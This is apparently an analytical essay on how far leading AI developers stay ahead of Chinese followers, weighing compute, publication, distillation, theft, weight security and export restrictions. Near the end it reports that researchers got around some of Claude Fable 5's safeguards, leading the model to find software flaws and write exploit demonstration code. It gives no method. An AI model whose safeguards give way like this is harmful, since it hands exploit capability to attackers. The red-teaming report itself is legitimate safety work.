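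Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first period, scoring 30 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, scoring 85 per cent. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold over that time. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. They conclude that a firm or country is unlikely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals.

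Know-how mattered much more among smaller models. The compute major developers needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

### How well the result holds up

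The 77 and 88 per cent are shares of a model's whole performance, apparently counted up from a tiny model with about a millionth of Llama 2's compute. The change between the two top models is more informative. The table gives its sources in log-odds, first as Mertens and colleagues report them, and then as they would be with the coefficients the study found for the larger half of the major developers' models:

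| Source of the improvement | Using all 809 models | Using 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute is the largest source in both cases, but among larger models, shared progress and the developer's advantage together nearly equal it. The second column is rough because it is based on few models. It may also understate the importance of compute because of random errors in the compute estimates.

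Those errors could be large. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the study uses an outsider's estimate. If the real figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute's contribution in the first column would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which left DeepSeek V3 as the top model, and compute again contributed most. However, the contributions they list for that comparison add up to 1.2, not the 2.5 they give as the total or the 1.8 implied by the two scores.

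The study is least informative about the most secretive companies. It estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the margin of error runs from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. Microsoft's estimated 60-fold advantage is more certain, though some of it may come from compute that the study did not count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that estimates usually leave out the compute used for a larger model whose outputs helped train a smaller one. It cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what such artificial training data can do.

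ν also doesn't capture every secret. If a company discovers a method and its rivals copy it within months, most of the gain appears in the equation as shared progress. If the company keeps the method secret but uses it in only one model, the gain appears in ε. The study can therefore find that lasting secrets contributed little at the frontier, but it cannot measure how much longer followers would have taken if leaders had kept more secrets.

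The findings also come mostly from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. On a mathematics test, compute's share at the frontier was slightly lower, at about three-quarters, and shared progress produced an 11-fold gain instead of a 7.5-fold one.

The biggest change since the study's data end is in how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* says that American firms now spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which rely on this kind of training. When they included them, they found that progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, so the shift does not necessarily make know-how more important. Nobody outside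 the companies has enough data to repeat the study for the models of 2026.

### Methods that work better at scale

The equation assumes that a better method multiplies everybody's compute by the same amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, since revised) found that the most important methods don't. The researchers trained small models with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

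Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023 and estimate that the transformer had made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and all the other improvements they counted multiplied it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012. For a developer with very little compute, the same methods might have brought only a 20-fold gain.

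Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could use it, but developers with large data centres gained most. This strengthens the case that compute keeps leaders ahead, since a follower who knows a method but lacks chips may get little from it.

A gain is also harder to credit to compute alone when it depends on a method that helps more at larger scale. If Google had kept the transformer secret, rivals with large data centres would have lost far more than rivals with small ones. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more valuable over time. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the rise was not statistically significant. Both of the big changes that Gundlach and colleagues identify were public before the 809 models came out, so the data could not show the effect of keeping those changes secret.

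The extrapolation is from experiments with roughly 100,000 times less compute, and it does not cover reinforcement learning. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before rewards can teach it anything, but it found no conclusive evidence for this.

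Forethought argues that hiding methods works poorly while followers' compute is growing. If a method works much better at scale, even a clumsy version will clearly beat the old method once researchers have enough compute, so somebody will rediscover it. By the same reasoning, secrecy should work better against a follower that is short of chips and cannot run the large experiments that would show which ideas are good.

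There is some evidence that followers need more compute because leaders hide their know-how. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn what works from the leaders, they would need fewer experiments. But Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because leaders copy followers too.

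### Why yesterday's frontier gets cheaper

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

- Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain works out at about 3.5-fold a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to fivefold a year from the rising ability of the best models, after using Meta's Llama families to work out how much compute adds by itself. The margin of error runs from no gain at all to tenfold.
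- *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open-weight models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Its estimate is about threefold a year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level with the least compute, and arrives at 60-fold.

Estimates of how quickly AI models become more efficient differ partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one and so looks very efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves such models out. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

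These rates determine how long a follower must wait. Suppose it has a tenth of the compute that today's best model needed:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait if the follower's compute stays the same | Wait if its compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The follower gets these gains only if the better methods and data reach it. If half of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, stayed secret, the follower would gain only 1.7-fold a year, and its wait in the first row would double from 25 months to 50. Epoch AI thinks most of the gains may come from better data, which is easier to keep private than an idea.

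In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider a developer whose budget never grows. They point out that secrecy could slow this developer substantially, but the developer would still eventually reach any fixed level of capability unless shared progress stopped altogether. Cheaper chips would also help.

By the time a follower matches the leader's model, the leader will have a better one. Whether that matters depends on how long the tasks are that people want AI to do. Suppose a task has separate steps, and one mistake ruins the result. The leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of steps and the follower's in 1 per cent, so on a ten-step task they succeed 99 and 90 per cent of the time. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the success rates become 99.9 and 99 per cent, and hardly anybody would notice the difference. But the longest task that each can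 finish half the time grows from about 690 steps to 6,900 for the leader and from 69 to 690 for the follower, so the gap between them also grows tenfold.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between leaders and followers always closes eventually on a measure that has a maximum, such as a test score, but usually persists on a measure without one. A model that can reliably exploit a particular software flaw is dangerous whoever is ahead, so for abilities like that, a lead in compute only delays followers. When two armies' AI systems fight each other, it matters which is better, and there the lead could last.

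### Nine times China's compute

In another Forethought paper, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, not being a few months ahead in research. Parrack therefore thinks the United States can safely slow its frontier research, as long as it keeps using AI widely.

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the two had equally good AI, this might make the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast, rather than 3.5 times, because some work has to wait for other work. The 1.9 figure is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan's model uses the same square-root rule. With equally good AI, the American lab could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

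Compute also runs the finished models. If American and Chinese AI were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and army. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument might fail:

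**China might pool its compute while American companies cannot.** Parrack's own figures make this a serious objection. If the leading Chinese lab has a quarter of China's compute, an American lab with 3.5 times that lab's compute still has less than China as a whole. A single Chinese national project could then do research slightly faster than any one American company.

**Export controls might fail during a slowdown**, which would shrink the nine-to-one ratio. The ratio could shrink in the longer run anyway. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says China may make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre.

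The United States might lose its lead by accident. If an American lab did research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both have equally good AI. If China's models were better, they would speed up Chinese research more, so the American lab would have less of a speed advantage and take longer to catch up.

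The ratio of American to Chinese compute is uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States' share of compute capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12, or about six to one. 80,000 Hours' more recent estimate is 16 to one. The institute's 16 to one for the top labs is also far higher than Parrack's 3.5 to one for a single pair of labs, though the two figures compare different companies.

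How much secrecy matters depends heavily on which of these is closer to the truth. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 16-fold advantage amounts to a 13-month lead, but a 3.5-fold advantage amounts to only six months. Secrets that tripled efficiency would add five months in either case, which would nearly double the smaller lead but extend the larger one only modestly. Nobody has measured how much more efficient the leaders' secrets make them. Mertens and colleagues' figures imply that OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, equivalent to a lead of about seven months, but the margin of error is so wide that OpenAI may have had no efficiency advantage at all.

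## How particular advances reached rivals

These estimates are too uncertain to settle how much secrets are worth, and they do not show how followers obtain them. The histories of particular advances are better evidence of that. In the four cases below, developers hid more each time. OpenAI published GPT-3's methods and withheld only the weights. With GPT-4 it kept the methods secret too, and with o1 it also hid the model's reasoning from users. Anthropic at first did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

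### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and then sold access to the model, but never released the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers came to have similar models.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. It finished the model, called Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out, but did not announce it for another year, so OpenAI's lead looked longer than it was. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and published an equally good model, OPT-175B, 23 months after the original.

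Compute was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Training data was cheap by comparison. Published papers supplied most of the ideas, and free software also made the job easier. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to build a copy with donated computing time but never got enough chips. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, explain part of the saving.

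### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or how the model was trained. Epoch AI finds that a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index 14 months later, in May 2024.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024. China therefore took only two or three months longer than Anthropic to catch up. Chip restrictions applied only to China, so they cannot explain most of the delay. It might be due to OpenAI's secrecy about its methods, the cost of training such a large model, or both.

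Both figures count from GPT-4's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI had finished training the model 218 days earlier. Counted from then, the Chinese lag would be about 21 months, minus however long the Chinese developer held back its own model.

OpenAI also gave its followers time to catch up by spending the next year more on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster than on making it smarter. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, one of the resulting versions, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on four tests combined. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI had needed for the original GPT-4.

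### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, but kept the details secret and did not show users the reasoning itself. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. It published the weights and a description of the method, and let users read the model's reasoning.

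That month, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. He thought DeepSeek's real innovation was V3, the model it had built R1 from. In his view, adding reasoning to V3 was probably very cheap, because this kind of reinforcement learning was so new that nobody had spent much on it. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, so any company with a good enough starting model could afford to build a reasoning model. Amodei expected that to change once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

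Amodei runs a competitor of both companies, and his prediction made the chip restrictions he was defending look more useful. The prediction has not clearly come true, since Chinese developers still matched the leading American models of late 2025 within about six months.

How closely R1 matched o1 depends on the test. Cloutier and colleagues put R1 12 points behind on their combined score, and find that DeepSeek took eight and a half months to close the gap, with a revised version in May 2025.

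OpenAI had also revealed the direction of its research before the release by publishing a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning and by hiring Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI that plans ahead. By mid-2024, every major AI company was publishing research on letting models think for longer.

US security agencies say that DeepSeek also used the outputs of American models to train V3 and R1. That may be true, but DeepSeek described a version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek therefore seems to have found a working method of its own, even if copied answers saved it some effort.

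### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was a real advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put it roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

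The public did not have to wait long for something similar. In June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, compares it with American models that include Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | The two best American models in the comparison |
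|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5 | 83.6 and 83.8 |
| ExploitBench | 54.4 | 76.5 and 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, with six hours | 130 | 247 and 293 |

CyberGym is the least demanding of these. The model starts with a known bug and has to produce an input that triggers it, as noze's *GLM-5.3* explains, so it does not have to find the bug or take control of the program. The score also depends on how much information the model gets. In the benchmark's original tests, one model's success rate rose from 3 to 17 per cent as the testers gave it more. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's tests itself, and four days after the announcement the model was not yet on CyberGym's public leaderboard.

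Harder government tests show a wider gap, though they covered different Chinese models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly available American models succeeded in six and seven of ten. Britain's AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, but warns that this estimate does not predict whether they will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

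Z.ai did well on CyberGym without needing Anthropic's methods. Axios reports that it trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it did so without replacing the underlying model. Triggering a bug suits this kind of training because a computer can automatically check whether the program crashed.

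Other Chinese firms were trying to match Mythos. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the security company 360 claimed in June to have done so with Tulongfeng, a system that combines AI models with security data and automated tools. Nobody outside the company had confirmed this.

### Is replication getting faster?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras. In each one, a leading company makes a new approach work and jumps ahead, and then its rivals identify the approach, copy it and close the gap. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era:

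| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Revised DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The catch-up time seems to halve with each era, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, and other reasonable choices would weaken it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Meta's Llama 3 70B already scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024, which would cut the first figure by three months. In the third era, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, and an open-weight model took six months to match GPT-5.2. With both changes, the times would be about 14, 8.5 and six months, a slower decline.

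Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer safety testing explains the change, because companies held back models in the past too. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos at most 114 days before it released Fable 5, about half as long as OpenAI held back GPT-4. They are less sure that benchmarks measure what matters, because they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their own tests.

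Leading models also spend less time in first place. After GPT-4's year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, no model lasted much longer than three months, and the typical one lasted seven weeks, The Decoder reports. But all those leaders were American, so the shorter leads are little evidence about Chinese followers. Even among American companies, the cause may be more frequent releases rather than faster copying. OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to release a new model every 51 days on average, compared with 213 days in the first era, and the leader changes often when companies make frequent small improvements.

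Rivals can probably replicate advances faster than they used to, especially when a new approach is still cheap to try. The average lag is still a matter of months and has not shrunk much, because the leaders keep advancing too.

### Publication

Publishing a method makes it available to every rival at once, and a single paper can greatly reduce the compute they need. In 2022 DeepMind published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Rethink Priorities estimates that this result alone cut the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third.

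Rethink Priorities describes a "diffusion cascade", in which each release of a dataset, software tool or detail of method makes the next copy of a model easier to build, even if nobody publishes the model itself. Delaying publication can therefore help a leader. OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed other developers, though he did not estimate by how much.

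### Knowing that something works

Rivals can gain from learning that something is possible, even if they learn nothing about how to do it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after the first runner did. Its main example outside language models is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited information about it.

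The best estimate of the effect's size concerns GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but they did not know how useful it would be. Cottier's best guess is that the news sped up their work by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. He thinks publicity helped GPT-3's followers more than free computing time or free software did.

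This estimate is based partly on interviews. It includes the effect of the paper's technical content, so it is an upper limit on the effect of the news alone. That effect may also be smaller today. In 2020 most companies doubted that larger language models were worth the money, but now they all expect further progress and mainly need to know which approach to try next.

A company that sells or publicizes a model shows its rivals that such a model can be built, even if it keeps its methods secret. Anthropic did not let the public use Mythos Preview, but it announced what the model could do, and Chinese companies then knew what to aim for.

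### People who change jobs

Researchers who move take their skills with them, and their hiring alone can reveal a plan, as Brown's move to OpenAI did. But nobody seems to have measured how much these moves contribute to followers' progress. Epoch AI mentions only that researchers often leave companies with a lot of compute for ones with less, such as leaving OpenAI for the French company Mistral, and that others move in the opposite direction.

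Cottier's estimates imply that excellent staff and hardware together were worth about as much as a fivefold increase in the compute budget for copying GPT-3. He estimated that only the three to seven best AI laboratories had the staff and hardware to copy the model with $2 million of compute. With $10 million, a developer would have room for more mistakes and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. Both budgets are very uncertain.

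That is a large effect for so few people, but it does not obviously favour China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Since most Chinese researchers in America stay there, China probably gains more from the people it trains at home than from those who leave American companies.

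### Distillation

A language model writes one token (a piece of text) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. In textbook distillation, a student model learns to reproduce all of a teacher model's probabilities. A rival that pays for access to the teacher usually sees only the teacher's output tokens, so it trains its own model to produce the same text.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers works because a good answer is much harder to find than to imitate. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts must produce and check about 1,000 answers to get one correct solution to learn from. A stronger model can supply a worked solution in a single reply.

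DeepSeek showed how well this works when it trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. Epoch AI gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
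| | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

A student model can perform nearly as well as its teacher if it is not too small, and it needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas Alibaba had pre-trained one of its Qwen models on 18 trillion.

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and the White House had sent out a memorandum condemning such campaigns. The Korea Times reports that in September Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests on to Claude.

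The US government made its fullest statement on distillation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

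The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they complain that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and hid who they were. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which disguise a customer's country, and spread their requests over many paid accounts. By mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the value of the distilled data.

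The Chinese government called the allegations groundless and pointed out that many AI companies use distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested. She thought they mattered anyway, because the US government had concentrated on controlling chips and was only now noticing that a model's outputs could transfer technology too.

American AI companies have a commercial interest in these accusations. Cheap Chinese models take customers from them, and it is easier to ask the government to restrain a rival for copying than for competing well. The agencies do not sell AI, but they are not neutral. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that distillation threatened to close the gap with American companies. The accusations may still be true, and companies can see in their records who uses their models heavily. But they cannot tell from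 the amount of text a customer took how much it improved the customer's model.

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei explained DeepSeek's success without appealing to distillation, though he took no position on whether distillation had occurred. He attributed V3's low cost to good engineering and the usual yearly fall in training costs, and noted that the cost of one training run excludes a company's other research spending.

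Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed similar models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its recipe. In one comparison, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller model probably distilled from it, only 56 per cent of the time. Small distilled models do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

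If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a fourfold saving would be worth almost seven months. That would be enough to explain why the Chinese lag is only about half as long as compute alone would suggest. Distillation is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because Chinese developers also learn from papers and make their own discoveries.

Distillation is also probably not the core of their work. A model needs practice to carry out long tasks, so its developer must still build training environments and run reinforcement learning in them. MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments also suggests that distillation is not central.

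The White House memorandum itself argued that distilled models only seem comparable to the original on selected benchmarks and do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model that outperforms the original at a skill must have learned part of that skill elsewhere.

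### Theft

In the best-known court case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 with stealing confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described the chips and software that Google's AI data centres use to train large models, but did not include a model's weights. They could help a company with plenty of chips use them better, but the conviction does not show that they improved any Chinese model.

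Weights have leaked too, though not from a frontier model. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put the weights online. Leaking them was easier than breaking into a company's servers, because Meta had already sent the file to many people.

Broader claims have less evidence behind them. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were becoming more aggressive in stealing American AI. He also argued for stronger government offices to deal with the problem. In their September statement, by contrast, the security agencies accused the six companies of misusing access to the models, which is different from stealing the weights.

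Rethink Priorities left theft out of its 2022 study because theft did not seem to have played a part so far. That is weak evidence that none had happened, since a successful theft might never come to light. The Chinese models released since then are somewhat better evidence. A Chinese company that stole and released a current frontier model would suddenly have drawn level with the leader, and no Chinese model has done that on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. This does not rule out that a government stole a model and used it only in private, or that a company stole methods and used them to improve its own models gradually.

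### Rediscovery by AI

A follower may soon be able to ask an AI system to work out a hidden method. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues asked whether AI would reduce how long secrets can be kept. Good security can protect facts about people, such as what ministers decided at a meeting, although AI may become good at guessing them. But clever people can rediscover a hidden algorithm without a spy or leak, as American academics did with GCHQ's cryptography, and a capable enough AI could do the same.

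They leave the question open and warn that studying existing models will not answer it in time, because governments need to know what future models will uncover. Cottier estimates that rivals would have taken about six months longer without the news of GPT-3. That estimate is a rough starting point, and it dates from before AI could help much.

AI should shorten such delays, but it will also help the leader find new methods. The number of methods that only the leader has is roughly the rate at which it finds them multiplied by the time each one stays secret. If it finds two a month and each stays secret for six months, it has 12. If AI triples the rate of discovery but halves the time each method stays secret, the leader will have 18 and be further ahead, even though each secret is worth less.

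Which effect is stronger depends partly on compute. Epoch AI expects that companies with more chips will be able to run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the gap. A follower's AI can suggest hundreds of ideas, but testing them still takes chips.

### Which routes secrecy closes

Hiding methods affects only some of these routes. Keeping the model off the market closes more of them:

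| Route | If a company hides its methods but sells the model | If it also keeps the model off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Closed | Closed |
| Knowing that it works | Open | Open, unless the company also hides the result |
| Staff who leave | Mostly open | Mostly open |
| Distillation | Open | Closed, apart from any partners with access |
| Theft | Depends on security | Depends on security |
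| Rediscovery | Open, but slower without hints | Open, but slower without hints |

Since 2023 the leading American companies have mostly done what the middle column describes. They have closed the route that most helped GPT-3's followers with their methods, but left open the one that security agencies now complain about. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, and for about two months sold the public no comparable model. Hiding the result as well would have defeated part of Anthropic's purpose, because software maintainers had to know that such a model existed before they would hurry to fix their programs.

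## What leaders restrict, and whether it pays

AI companies now hide most of what they learn about training models. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to treat finished models as products that companies might need permission to export. A restriction is worthwhile only if the delay it causes outweighs its disadvantages, many of which fall on the country that imposes it.

### Methods

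In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. By late 2026, the secrecy also affected research into AI's risks.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw training and compute data, looked at test results for unreleased models and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI").

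In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi regretted that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

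Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) omitted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that METR noted. The companies had less reason to censor that report, because knowing how an agent might misbehave does not help a rival train a better one.

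Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is plausible, because METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and a rival with a good model of its own could copy the most successful uses. But nobody has estimated how many months the redactions gained Anthropic.

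### Weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security for model weights by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and level 5 should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

Google DeepMind uses a similar scale, and Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that the company admitted to being at the lowest level. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most companies at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research. In a talk, *Security*, a leader of a task force of about 40 people from across the industry said the group wants American laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years, though this would not commit any company to paying for it.

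Aschenbrenner expects Level 5 security to require data centres with no connection to outside networks, offices built to prevent eavesdropping, constant monitoring of staff and less freedom for them to leave. He wants the same protection for the computers that run finished models. But a company cannot sell access over the internet from a data centre with no outside connection, so this kind of security suits only models the company keeps for itself.

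A later RAND report applies the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These insights are far harder to contain than model weights because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, while a company can keep its weights in a few guarded places.

### Access

The leading American developers refuse to serve customers in China and look for accounts that seem to be distilling their models. Chinese companies have evaded both measures through resellers and many separate accounts. In June 2026 the US government tried a much blunter restriction.

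Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The American law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

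A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

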